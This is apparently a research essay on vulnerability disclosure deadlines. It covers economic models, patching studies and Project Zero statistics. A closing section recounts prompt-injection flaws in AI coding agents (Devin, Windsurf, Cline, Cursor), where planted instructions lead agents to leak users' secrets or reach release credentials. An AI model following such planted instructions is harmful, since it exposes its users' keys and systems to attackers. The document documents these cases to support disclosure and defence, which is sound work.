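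The coordinator and the vendor learn of a flaw on day 0. The coordinator sets a protected period of T days, and the vendor, knowing T, decides to release its patch on day τ. Meanwhile attackers may find the flaw for themselves at any time. If they have not found it by day T and there is still no patch, they learn of it when the coordinator publishes. Users lose money from the day the attackers know until the day of the patch. The vendor picks the τ that makes this sum as small as possible:

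C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

C(τ) is what it costs the vendor to have a patch ready by day τ. It falls as τ rises, because a vendor in a hurry has to take programmers off other work. L(τ, T) is the users' expected loss, and λ, the internalised loss, is the share of it that the vendor bears through lost sales and a damaged reputation. If λ were 1, the vendor would count its users' losses in full. In practice customers bear most of the harm, so λ is usually well below 1.

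To work out L, let l(y) be what users lose when attackers have known about an unpatched flaw for y days, and let F(s) be the chance that attackers have found the flaw by day s, with f(s) the corresponding probability density. If the patch arrives within the protected period, only independent discovery matters:

L = ∫₀^τ l(τ − s) f(s) ds

If the patch arrives after the coordinator has published, the attackers who had not found the flaw by then also have to be counted:

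L = ∫₀^T l(τ − s) f(s) ds + (1 − F(T)) l(τ − T)

The vendor keeps delaying as long as another day saves it more in patching costs than it adds to the vendor's own share of the losses. For society as a whole, the best time to stop is when another day's saving equals the whole of the extra loss. When the vendor's share, λ, is below 1, it delays past that point, even if it is neither lazy nor ignorant, because most of the losses from the delay fall on other people.

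A shorter protected period leads the vendor to patch sooner because the vendor bears a share of users' expected losses, which grow faster once the flaw is public. Before publication, a day without a patch hurts users only if attackers happen to have found the flaw, whereas after publication every such day exposes them. The coordinator can therefore put more pressure on the vendor only by putting users in more danger. It has to weigh the days it gains against the attacks that publication makes possible, so the best protected period is usually neither zero nor unlimited.

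In the model, the threat to publish works only if the vendor gives some weight, λ, to its users' losses. If λ is zero, publishing has no effect on the vendor's decision. The higher λ is, the more effect shortening the deadline by a day has on the date of the patch. The model therefore oddly implies that a finder can most easily press vendors that already care about their users, while those with the worst incentives respond least to a shorter deadline.

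### A worked example

In an example from Arora, Telang and Xu, a patch produced in τ days costs C(τ) = 50,000/τ^0.75, which is about 8,900 for 10 days and 2,300 for 60. Users lose l(y) = 25y² when attackers have the flaw for y days, so doubling that time from 10 days to 20 raises the loss from 2,500 to 10,000. Attackers are equally likely to discover the flaw on any of the next 300 days. The vendor bears a tenth of its users' losses, so λ = 0.1.

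If the coordinator never publishes, the expected loss to users is τ³/36, where τ is the day the vendor patches. The vendor patches just before day 60, when waiting one more day would save it about 29 in patching costs and add about 295 to its users' losses, of which it would bear 29. If the coordinator publishes immediately, users lose 25τ² and the vendor patches near day 26.

The table shows the result of each policy. For comparison, it also shows the best possible result if the flaw stayed secret and the vendor counted all its users' losses as its own. Social cost is the cost of the patch plus users' losses.

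| Policy | Day of patch | Cost of patch | Loss to users | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant disclosure | 25.7 | 4,390 | 16,450 | 20,840 |
| 40-day deadline | 46.4 | 2,810 | 3,660 | 6,480 |
| Secrecy | 59.5 | 2,340 | 5,840 | 8,170 |
| Secrecy, with λ = 1 | 32.2 | 3,700 | 930 | 4,630 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.)

Patch speed alone is a poor way to judge a disclosure policy. Of the policies in the table, instant disclosure gets the fastest patch and causes users by far the largest losses. It brings the patch forward by 34 days, but attackers know about the flaw for all 26 days that remain, and users lose nearly three times as much as under secrecy.

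The 40-day deadline does much better, because attackers have only about a 13 per cent chance of finding the flaw by themselves before it expires. Suppose the vendor still has no patch on day 50. Under secrecy, waiting another day would save it about 40 and cost it 21, so it would wait. Once the deadline has passed, waiting would still save it about 40 but cost it 63, so it will have patched before day 50. Forty days is also close to the best deadline for these numbers.

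The vendor still misses the deadline by six days. The coordinator publishes, and by the time the vendor patches on day 46, publication has caused users losses of nearly 900. Schelling thought that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out, so by his test this one only partly succeeds. The vendor lets the deadline pass because, under this loss function, the first day of exposure does little damage. If users lost the same amount on every day of exposure, the expected cost of delay would jump on the day of publication, and a vendor might well patch exactly on time. Arora, Telang and Xu find that vendors sometimes patch exactly at the deadline.

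The example also shows more exactly how a caring vendor is easier to press. Shortening the 40-day deadline by one more day brings the patch forward by almost two-thirds of a day for the vendor with λ = 0.1, but by a bit less than half a day for a vendor that bears only a hundredth of its users' losses. The 40-day deadline as a whole has a bigger effect on the careless vendor, moving its patch from about day 110 under secrecy to about day 76, compared with a change of 13 days for the caring vendor. But this is only because the careless vendor would otherwise patch so late, and even with the deadline it leaves users unprotected for a month longer than the caring vendor does.

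Now suppose that no patch is possible and that people will go on using the product for 300 days. If the flaw stays secret, users can expect to lose 750,000 over that time. If the coordinator publishes at once, they lose 2,250,000, three times as much, with no benefit, because the vendor has no patch to release sooner. A 40-day deadline only postpones the harm, and users still lose about 1,730,000. The totals are so large, and immediate publication triples them, because this example assumes that the damage accelerates for as long as the product is in use. A real attack might level off, but publication would still increase users' losses under almost any other assumption. A finder who cares about users therefore has no reason to carry out the threat in this case, and a vendor that understands this has no reason to believe it.

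### Work-arounds and warnings

Everything so far assumes that users can do nothing until the vendor acts. Arora, Telang and Xu also consider the case where some users can apply a work-around once they know about the flaw. Because publication then helps those users directly, they find that a coordinator has more leverage over the vendor and should shorten the protected period. ERNW's advice to delete the headphones' pairing is one such work-around. A finder who can offer such advice has less reason to hesitate before publishing, so the vendor has more reason to believe the threat.

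Work-arounds can also hurt the users who have none. In the worked example, suppose that half the users can protect themselves completely as soon as the flaw is public. Under instant disclosure, the vendor patches on day 33 rather than day 26, because only half as many customers are exposed and its share of the losses is smaller. The unprotected half lose about 13,600, compared with about 8,200 if nobody had a work-around. Users' total losses still fall modestly here, but Arora, Telang and Xu show that they can rise in some circumstances. The administrators on Bugtraq who wrote their own fixes may therefore have slightly reduced the pressure on slow vendors.

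A longer protected period does not always lead to a more careful patch in a version of the model where the vendor chooses the patch's quality, which affects how many users install it. A vendor with a long deadline may start work later.

A more useful extension adds a term, ψ, for a public warning that hurts the vendor without hurting its users. For example, a statement that a company has left a serious flaw unpatched for four months may embarrass it in front of customers while telling attackers almost nothing. The coordinator can then put pressure on the vendor without first putting users in danger, as ordinary disclosure would.

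In the worked example, a little embarrassment might be enough to make the vendor patch sooner. Suppose the coordinator keeps the details secret but will issue a warning on day 40 if there is no patch, and the warning would cost the vendor a one-time fixed sum. Patching on day 40 instead of day 59 costs the vendor about 400 more in total. If it expects the warning to cost more than that, it will patch on exactly day 40, and the coordinator never has to issue the warning. The social cost is about 4,900, compared with 6,500 under the ordinary 40-day deadline. But the vendor must be able to avoid the warning by patching. If it will be embarrassed on day 40 whatever it does, the embarrassment gives it no reason to patch sooner, which is Schelling's point about assurances.

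TippingPoint's contracts kept researchers from disclosing flaws until there was a patch. In August 2006 it therefore began to put pressure on slow vendors by publishing a list of their names, the number of flaws each had yet to fix, the flaws' severity and the dates it had reported them. Its director of security research told Dark Reading that responsible disclosure does not always work when vendors are slow to respond. Publishing such a list resembles a tactic that Schelling noted some landlords prefer to eviction, which is turning off the tenant's water. Little happens on the first day, but the discomfort grows, and the tenant can end it by leaving.

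The list was embarrassing. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, counted 61 flaws on it, 56 of them high-severity, which had been waiting an average of 122 days. Some had waited more than nine months. Microsoft, HP, Apple, IBM and Oracle were all on the list. CERIAS asked how leaving a serious known flaw unfixed for so long could be responsible. Without a comparison of waiting times before and after the list appeared, these figures cannot show that it made vendors fix flaws faster. A list that names nearly every large vendor may also not embarrass any of them much, since a customer annoyed with one will find its competitors there too. Project Zero's trial of early announcements relies on similar publicity, but it keeps the threat to publish the details later.

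A warning can also reveal more than the finder intends. If it names a small product with few parts, a skilled attacker may know where to look, and the warning starts to hurt users as well. Real warnings therefore only approach the ideal that the ψ term describes.

### When a deadline removes the reason to patch

In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the vendor chooses when to patch but not whether to. In their example, the cost of a patch falls over time while the losses from an unpatched flaw grow. Any vendor that bears even a small share of those losses will therefore patch eventually, and a deadline can only make it patch sooner.

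In *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007) model a vendor that can decide not to patch at all. They find that when a flaw affects a single vendor, a coordinator who chooses the right policy can always get a patch, but they deny that the threat of publication is the reason. For some vendors the right policy is to set no deadline, because a deadline would remove their incentive to patch. This contradicts the common belief among finders that a deadline at least pushes a vendor towards a fix.

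This can happen in the worked example if publication does all its damage quickly, with the cost of the patch and the share λ = 0.1 unchanged. Users lose 20,000 within a few days and then protect themselves or stop using the product, so a later patch would save them nothing. With no deadline, the vendor patches just before day 60, at a total cost to itself of about 2,900, because leaving the flaw open for the life of the product would cost it far more. With a 40-day deadline, patching in time would cost the vendor about 3,300, while letting the coordinator publish would cost it about 2,200, so it lets the coordinator publish and never writes the patch. The social cost rises from about 8,200 to nearly 21,800.

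In this version, the deadline raises the cost of patching, because the vendor has to hurry, and lowers the cost of not patching, because publication ends the vendor's losses instead of leaving them to grow. In the original example, only the first effect is possible. The two papers therefore disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether a vendor can give up and whether its losses continue if it does.

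Both sets of assumptions fit some real companies. A vendor such as Microsoft cannot abandon a product that millions of people will go on using for years, and an open flaw brings it bad publicity and angry customers until it is fixed. The vendor of EZPhotoSales was closer to the other case. Its product was small and might have needed rewriting, so it could reasonably have accepted the bad publicity and left the flaw unfixed. It released a patch anyway, which suggests caution in predicting a vendor's behaviour from its size. Neither paper measured how vendors behave, and a finder writing a first email knows neither the cost of the patch nor λ. The finder therefore has to guess which kind of vendor it is dealing with, and a wrong guess can leave users with a public flaw and no fix.

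A threat to publish is riskier when a flaw affects several vendors. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan show that even the best policy may then fail to get a patch from all of them, because the same publication date applies to vendors with different costs and incentives. When a single date does work for every vendor, the best time to allow before publication is between the shortest and longest periods the coordinator would have given them separately, so the coordinator should not simply wait for the slowest. ERNW had this problem with the headphones. Some brands responded much more readily than others, but publishing the details for one brand would have revealed them for every brand that used Airoha's chips.

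## Did the threat make vendors patch faster?

Arora, Telang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied real vendors and found that they patched sooner once a flaw was public. It is harder to tell whether the threat of publication also makes vendors hurry, because when the threat works, the vendor patches in time and there is no early publication to study. The best evidence on threats comes from Project Zero, which has counted how often vendors meet its deadlines, but it has no similar flaws without a deadline for comparison.

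### Patches before and after publication

The main study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). It covers 420 vulnerabilities from September 2000 to August 2003. The same flaw often affected several vendors' products, and each vendor had to release its own patch, so the study has 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs.

A hazard model estimates the chance that a vendor that has not yet patched a flaw will do so on a given day. Comparing average waiting times would have been misleading, because some vendors still had no patch when the study ended and many flaws were secret for part of the wait and public for the rest. In a hazard model, a vendor that never patches still counts for every day of the study, and a flaw that becomes public on day 30 counts as secret until then and as public afterwards. The model then estimates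 how much publication multiplies the daily chance of a patch, allowing for other influences such as the severity of the flaw.

In the 2010 study, publication multiplied a vendor's chance of patching on any given day by nearly two and a half. The time this saves depends on how quickly the vendor would have patched anyway. If a vendor has a 1 per cent daily chance of patching while a flaw is secret, it takes 100 days on average, and raising the chance to 2.4 per cent cuts the wait to about 42 days. A vendor that starts with a 5 per cent chance goes from 20 days to about 8. For the flaws in the study, instant disclosure saved about 35 days. The similar saving in the worked example above is a coincidence, because the costs in that example were illustrative.

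*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reported that disclosure made a patch 137 per cent more likely. That is about the same multiple as in the later version, but the estimate of the time saved by instant disclosure was different, at almost 29 days. The multiple therefore seems more stable than the number of days. The earlier version also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies.

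All of these estimates measure the effect of publication. They don't show how vendors behave before a publication date that a finder has set. The method even counts a successful threat as evidence that vendors patch without publication. If a vendor patches on day 40 because CERT will publish on day 45, the flaw is still secret when the patch arrives. The patch therefore raises the estimated chance of a patch for secret flaws, which makes the effect of publication look smaller.

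Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled, which may partly reflect the threat of disclosure. CERT's 45-day deadline applied to nearly all the reports it passed on during the study. But Arora and colleagues suggested in 2006 that vendors responded faster to CERT because it had better lines of communication with them and they valued its analysis. The study cannot separate these explanations, because vendors that heard from CERT got the analysis and the deadline together. Comparing CERT's cases before and after it adopted the deadline might have helped, but the data begin only a month before the change.

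### Which flaws finders publish

A better test would be to choose at random which new flaws to publish. In the real data, the people who found the flaws chose which ones to publish and when, so public and secret flaws may have differed from the start.

This could bias the result in either direction. Finders who followed Rain Forest Puppy's policy published early only when a vendor was unresponsive. Slow vendors would then account for a disproportionate share of the published flaws, and the study would understate how much publication speeds up patching. But a finder may also publish when a patch is nearly ready, as one reader suspected had happened with EZPhotoSales, and the study would then overstate the effect. Attackers may also already be using the flaw, and their attacks may hurry both the finder and the vendor. Controlling for severity or the type of vendor removes only recorded differences,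 and a database is unlikely to show how hard a flaw was to repair or how a vendor had behaved in private emails.

The 1,429 pairs are also not all independent, because each flaw affected 3.4 vendors on average and publishing it for one usually reveals it for all of them. The study therefore covers at most about 420 separate decisions to publish, and it provides relatively little evidence about flaws that affect only one small vendor.

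The figures in a 2016 reanalysis are evidence against the 2010 study, although the reanalysis seemed to support it. Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, used data that the researchers had made public, taken from the US government's National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. In his first plot, public flaws went unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about, the opposite of what supporters of disclosure would expect. Jones suspected that finders tended to report the most severe flaws privately and that vendors dealt with those first.

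To allow for severity, Jones fitted a Cox model, a widely used kind of hazard model, in which the event is the release of a patch. A positive coefficient for private reporting therefore means a higher daily chance of a patch and a shorter wait. His average coefficient is about 0.3, and e^0.3 is about 1.35, so vendors were 35 per cent more likely to patch a private report on any given day, as his graph also suggests. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reverses the direction, concluding that patches for privately reported flaws took 35 per cent longer on average, which would agree with the 2010 study. Jones later added a better-fitting model, with a figure of 63 per cent, which he also described as a longer wait for private reports. If he read that model the same way, its direction needs reversing too.

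Severity alone cannot explain the gap, because the model already adjusts for it. The year matters much more. By Jones's coefficients, a privately reported flaw of average severity was about 2.8 times as likely as a public one to get a patch on a given day in 2001, and 1.4 times as likely in 2002. In 2003 the ratio was 0.7, so vendors had begun patching public flaws faster than private ones. An average over the three years hides this reversal. Jones also called the model's general quality very poor, so these figures are weak evidence.

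The remaining disagreement with the 2010 study probably comes from the data. Jones's model includes 2,081 patches, while the main study has only 1,429 pairs, so he was not repeating the same analysis. The main study used records from CERT and SecurityFocus. The National Vulnerability Database lists flaws that have become public, and a flaw known only to the vendor often becomes public when the vendor releases a patch. A private report that a vendor ignored may never appear there. The private reports in the database would then mostly be those on which vendors had acted, which would make vendors look faster at patching privately reported flaws than they were. CERT's deadline also covered ignored reports, so its records were less likely to miss them. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the gap reversed in 2003.

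### A threat from other vendors

In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), the same group, Arora, Forman and colleagues, tried to isolate the effect of expecting disclosure by using the number of vendors that shared a flaw. When one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack the other vendors' products. Each vendor therefore risks disclosure by any of the others, and the risk grows with their number. Customers can also compare vendors that sell similar products and punish the slow ones.

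By one estimate, the threat of disclosure brought a patch forward by about 24 days, and competition by 52. A vendor whose sales of the product were 10 per cent higher patched about two and a half days sooner. This fits the theory, since a vendor that sells more has more to lose.

The 24 days are the closest this research comes to measuring the effect of a threat, but the threat is unusual because the other vendor demands nothing and may patch first regardless of what the threatened vendor does. The threatened vendor can protect its users by patching in time, but it cannot bargain as it could with a finder. The result does support one assumption behind a finder's deadline, that vendors act on disclosure they expect as well as on disclosure that has happened.

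When more vendors share a flaw, patches may come sooner even if no vendor fears disclosure. The vendors often use the same code, so a repair by one may save the others some work. The journal version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), distinguishes instead between "direct" competition from vendors in the same market and an "indirect" effect from vendors in other markets with the same flaw, and finds support for both. The new term "indirect" is safer than one that refers to disclosure, because a vendor in another market cannot easily take customers away but can affect the date of a patch in ways other than revealing the flaw.

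### What publication cost vendors

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, used share prices to estimate what the publication of a flaw costs a vendor. They collected about 146 announcements of flaws from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, covering 18 listed vendors over more than five years. Their event study compared how a vendor's shares moved on the day of the news with the movement expected given the rest of the market.

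A vendor lost about 0.63 per cent of its market value, or $860 million on average, on the day a flaw in its software was announced. Its shares fell even though licence agreements limited vendors' liability for faulty software and investors already knew that all software has flaws. The two figures imply an average company worth more than $130 billion, so giants such as Microsoft must account for much of the dollar amount, and a typical software company would have lost far less.

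A vendor lost a further 0.8 per cent when it had no patch ready, which suggests how much it might save by patching before a finder's deadline. The figure may be too high, since the flaws without a patch may also have been the hardest to fix. Vendors did not lose more when an outsider had found the flaw than when they had found it themselves.

Telang and Wattal cite estimates that a security fix costs $2,000 to $9,000 during testing and more than four to eight times as much after release. Even after release, the repair would be a tiny part of an $860 million fall. If investors judged correctly, nearly all of the fall came from something else, such as lost sales or a damaged reputation, so λ, the vendor's share of its users' losses, was above zero for these companies. The study did not measure users' losses, so it does not show how far above zero λ was. The one-day effect may also have faded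 within the week. Flaws that reach a national newspaper are unusual, and most finders threaten a vendor with much less publicity.

Rivals had recognized that they could benefit commercially from news of a flaw. Telang and Wattal describe a security company that released an alert about a flaw in Check Point's firewall on the day Check Point usually held its American investor conference.

Investors also reacted more strongly to flaws that could expose confidential information, for which the fall was about 0.75 percentage points larger. Vendors seem to have similar priorities. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors were quicker to patch flaws that let an attacker read or alter data than flaws that mainly let an attacker put a system out of action. Vendors might do this because publication of data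 flaws would hurt them more, or because they care about their users, who may well suffer more from stolen data than from an hour without service.

The same study, which combined the National Vulnerability Database with government alerts and vendors' websites, found that vendors patched faster when they were under pressure from legislation. If patches arrive sooner, then, the threat of publication isn't necessarily the reason, since lawmakers may have been pressing the same companies at the same time.

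### What publication cost users

Faster patches help users less if publication also brings more attacks. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but that attacks also became more frequent once a flaw was public, then declined over time. This supports the model's central assumption, that a coordinator who publishes a flaw puts pressure on the vendor by exposing its users to attack.

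A rise in attacks after publication doesn't show whether users were better or worse off overall. That depends on whether the extra attacks did more damage than secret attacks would have done during the additional weeks without a patch. Counting attacks doesn't measure damage, since one intrusion at a bank may do more than thousands of failed attempts elsewhere. Part of the rise may also have begun before publication, if finders published flaws that attackers were already using.

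Google Project Zero reports that opportunistic attackers reuse the flaws it publishes before a patch about as often as those it publishes after one. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in defending its disclosure policy. The claim is still plausible for the flaws it studies, which are rarely much use to an attacker on their own. Many of the flaws published on Bugtraq in the early 2000s were easier to exploit, as the worms of 2001 had shown, so both accounts may be right about their own period.

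### Ten years of deadlines

Google Project Zero's record is the closest thing to a test of the threat, because the team sets a disclosure date in every report and nearly always keeps to it. By July 2025, the team counted 95.5 per cent of all its reports as fixed "under deadline", and 96.9 per cent of those made since February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day extension.

The extra fortnight accounts for much of this success. Of 1,927 reports since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days, or 85 per cent. They fixed another 238 in the extra fortnight, and the remaining 60 became public without a patch. Subtracting these from the lifetime totals leaves 204 earlier reports, of which vendors missed the deadline on 35, about 17 per cent. Since then they have failed to fix about 15 per cent within 90 days, which is hardly better. The share of missed deadlines has fallen from 17 per cent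 to 3 mainly because Project Zero now counts most late fixes as on time.

The table covers the record up to 2026. Its first row uses the mid-2019 figures quoted in AskWoody's *Google Project Zero*, and the second subtracts those figures from the July 2025 totals. The last two rows come from the lists that Project Zero has kept since its transparency trial began, *Reporting Transparency 2025* and the one for 2026. These two rows leave out reports whose 90 days had not yet run out, because some of those flaws had already been fixed quickly while the slower ones were still open, and counting only the fixes would make vendors look faster than they were.

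| Reports | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in next 14 days | Later or not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to mid-2019 | 1,434 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Mid-2019 to July 2025 | 493 | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| June 2025 to August 2026, other companies | 67 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| June 2025 to August 2026, Google | 17 | 29% | 18% | 53% |

In the past year, companies other than Google have met the 90-day limit about as often as vendors in general did a decade ago. Only two of their 67 flaws fall in the last column. One was Meta's, which took 148 days. The other was Samsung's, which had passed its deadline two days before the list was last updated and may still have been within the extra two weeks.

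Google did far worse. Nine of its 17 flaws took more than 104 days to fix or still had no fix. Between 2019 and 2021, it had fixed 53 of 56 within 90 days, according to Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero. Some of the change is due to the products involved. Google fixed all three recent flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, in time, and the late ones were all in Android or in components of Google's phones. Google Project Zero says that a patch usually arrives shortly after a missed deadline, but three of these arrived about 110 days after it, and the two still open since March were 141 days overdue at the last count. The threat of publication evidently has not been enough to get these flaws fixed on time, even though Project Zero is part of Google.

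These percentages also leave out flaws that a vendor declines to fix. In 2019 to 2021 there were 14 of them among 376 reports.

The share of flaws fixed by the deadline can stay steady even as vendors patch faster, because a fix on day 20 counts the same as one on day 89. According to Schoen, fixes took an average of 67 days for flaws reported in 2019, 54 for those reported in 2020 and 52 for those reported in 2021. But he warns that the sample is small and that Project Zero's researchers choose their own targets, so a change in what they study could look like a change in how vendors behave.

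In his figures for 75 flaws in three open-source browsers, a repair appeared in the public code after 9 days on average and took another 37 days to reach users. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, the second stage took 61 days. A vendor under pressure can therefore often save more time by changing its release schedule than by writing repairs faster. The delay also leaves users exposed, because attackers can read the public repair before users have it.

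Vendors seem to plan around the deadline. Project Zero reported 12 Windows flaws to Microsoft between July and December 2025, and Microsoft fixed all of them between day 75 and day 103, five within the 90 days and seven in the extra two weeks. Microsoft's monthly update schedule explains some of the delay, as Schoen had suggested of its earlier record, but not why none of the fixes came sooner. In 2026 Microsoft fixed two other Windows flaws in 8 and 19 days, though these may have been simpler or more urgent. The clustering still suggests that Microsoft treats the deadline as a target, which would make the threat effective against very long delays but give the company little reason to finish early.

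None of this shows how long the fixes would have taken without a deadline. The nearest comparison is with how slowly vendors fixed the flaws that Google's researchers reported before they set one. Google Project Zero says that one vendor's response to flaws in the same product became 40 per cent faster over seven years, and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates in response to the policy, but it names neither. Over seven years, a company may also have improved its testing, hired more staff or come under pressure from lawmakers.

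Schoen notes that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's, both because the team will publish and because its reports are reliable. A vendor might respond just as quickly to an equally good report with no deadline. But Project Zero also understands that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without deadlines. If that is right, the deadline does change what vendors do, but some of the time it saves is taken from fixing flaws that others reported without one.

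## AI flaws for which the threat still works

AI companies sell a good deal of ordinary software. A coding assistant is a model inside a program that stores files, runs commands and contacts other computers, and that program can have security holes like any other. Outsiders who test AI systems find flaws of three kinds:

- **Product flaws** are security holes in the software around a model, which may let an attacker steal a user's files, for example.
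- **Jailbreaks** are failures of a model's safeguards, in which a user gets an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse.
- **Dangerous capabilities** are in the model itself, whether or not its safeguards hold.

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product can pressure the company by threatening to disclose it, much as the L0pht pressured Microsoft. This works less well for a jailbreak, because the finder has less to threaten the developer with and the developer can offer less in return.

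### Security holes in AI products

Many recent flaws in AI products are in coding agents, which read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page and the model follows them as if the user had written them.

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace the Red, published 29 posts on AI flaws of this kind. He had first reported the flaws in coding agents privately to the vendors. Many fixed them quickly, some within days, but others ignored him for months, according to *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace the Red, 2025). He meant the series partly as pressure. One aim listed on the project's website, *The Month of AI Bugs* (Embrace the Red, 2025), is to draw attention to unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action".

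Eight of the 29 posts listed in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* are about three products, Devin, Windsurf and Cline. Rehberger told Devin's maker, Cognition, on 6 April that an attacker could make the agent send a user's passwords and keys to a stranger's computer. Cognition acknowledged the report within days but never answered his questions about a fix. He published after more than 120 days, according to Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*. Cline did not seem to be reading its security reports. Embrace the Red's *Cline* describes a flaw that Rehberger reported on 29 May and published about three months later, when it was still unfixed.

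Windsurf acknowledged Embrace the Red's report of 30 May and then stopped replying. The company had recently lost its chief executive and core team, which may explain the silence better than indifference does. After hearing nothing more, Embrace the Red published *Hijacking Windsurf* in August, which warned users but left out the text of the working attack. According to its next post on the product, *Windsurf*, the company got in touch almost at once and promised fixes, without giving a date.

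Other finders had similar trouble with Windsurf. Tenable (2025), a security company, reported the same weakness on 15 July and had no fix to offer users when it published. HiddenLayer (2025) reported a similar leak on 1 August and had heard nothing when it published on 17 October, so Windsurf's promise to Rehberger evidently did not lead it to answer everyone else.

Cline is the clearest case of a company repairing a flaw because it was published. In December 2025 it set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports filed on its public code site. Anyone could put instructions for the agent in a report's title, and from there reach the credentials that Cline used to send updates to its users. The researcher Adnan Khan reported this flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, also sent several emails and a message to the chief executive, and published after 39 days (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Cline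 could have removed the agent at any time after his report, but its own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), confirms that it did not deal with the report until he published, and that it then removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Cline's repair was incomplete because it deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February, someone used the credential it had missed to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, that version installed another, harmless program on users' machines. A newsletter, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), asked whether this was full disclosure gone wrong.

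Khan's post probably did not cause the theft of Cline's credential, or was not the main cause. Before he published, he had noticed signs of tampering in Cline's release system from 31 January to 3 February. Anyone who learned of the flaw from his post had only about half an hour to use it. But nobody has shown when the intruder took the credential. The affair supports the old worry about hurried repairs, although Cline had a week to find its mistake after Khan passed on an anonymous claim, on 10 February, that the stolen credentials still worked.

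### When the vendor disagrees

Cursor is a popular AI code editor. On Windows, if an attacker has put a program with a particular name in a project's folder, Cursor runs it as soon as a programmer opens the project. The security company Mindgard reported this on 15 December 2025. HackerOne, which runs Cursor's reporting programme, closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it and reproduced the flaw. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) lists a series of unanswered requests for updates. Mindgard told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, and published on 14 July.

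This comes closest to an explicit threat, and it seems to have failed, assuming HackerOne passed it on. Cursor replied publicly the day after publication. It admitted handling the report badly, but argued that customers are responsible for the projects they choose to open, and pointed them to an existing setting that restricts unfamiliar ones. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) objects that the setting is off by default and disables the AI features people use Cursor for.

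It is unclear whether Cursor has fixed the flaw. Forkast (2026) repeats a claim that Cursor silently fixed it on 13 July, the day before publication. If so, it is odd that Cursor's reply didn't mention it. Cursor also didn't answer when The Hacker News (2026) asked which version contained a fix. The newest version Mindgard had tested was from April.

In February Cursor had fixed a different flaw that another company reported, so it was not ignoring security reports in general. Its rivals were no quicker to fix this flaw. Another security company, Cymulate, had found the same weakness in tools from GitHub, Google and OpenAI, and none of the three had fixed it by 4 June. OpenAI, like Cursor, did not accept that it was a vulnerability. Customers annoyed with Cursor therefore had few better alternatives, so publication may have done the company little harm.

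Publication did help users protect themselves. Mindgard advised them to open unfamiliar projects only on an isolated or disposable system. Three days later the flaw had an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as high.

The table shows the six cases in which a finder published after failing to get a proper answer.

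| Product | Finder | Reported | Published | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Embrace the Red | 6 April 2025 | August 2025 | No fix known |
| Cline | Embrace the Red | 29 May 2025 | August 2025 | No fix known |
| Windsurf | Embrace the Red | 30 May 2025 | August 2025 | Fixes promised, no date |
| Windsurf | HiddenLayer | 1 August 2025 | 17 October 2025 | No fix known |
| Cline's release system | adnanthekhan | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | Flaw removed within 30 minutes |
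| Cursor | Mindgard | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2026 | Public reply, no confirmed fix |

Only one of the six cases has a confirmed fix that came after publication. The true number may be higher, because finders wrote most of these accounts on the day they published and may not have recorded later fixes. The cases also leave out every company that answered in time, including the many that Rehberger praised, so they cannot show how often a threat works.

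Publicity short of full disclosure got some quick answers. Mindgard had also reported flaws in Cline, on 27 August 2025. After two months without a substantive reply, it asked on LinkedIn whether anyone knew somebody at the company. Cline's head of engineering wrote the next day, and the flaws appeared to be gone by 31 October, before Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) came out. A similar appeal about Cursor got a reply from its head of security in two days. An answer did not guarantee a repair, however. When Rehberger opened a public ticket saying that nobody at Cline was looking at security reports, Cline closed it the same day but still did not discuss a fix. Like the public warning in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, such appeals give attackers almost no information. They may have got answers by embarrassing the companies or simply by reaching the right person.

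Product flaws can meet all five conditions for a threat to publish to work. These finders were free to publish and did so, and the companies had customers to lose. The companies also had a remedy that would make publication harmless, even for flaws that depend on prompt injection. Rehberger thinks there is no certain way to stop a model from following planted instructions, but the vendor can change the ordinary code around the model, for example by requiring the user's approval before the agent contacts an unknown website. Cursor's response shows that a vendor can have a remedy and still decide that bad publicity would hurt it less than applying the remedy.

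### What developers say about jailbreaks

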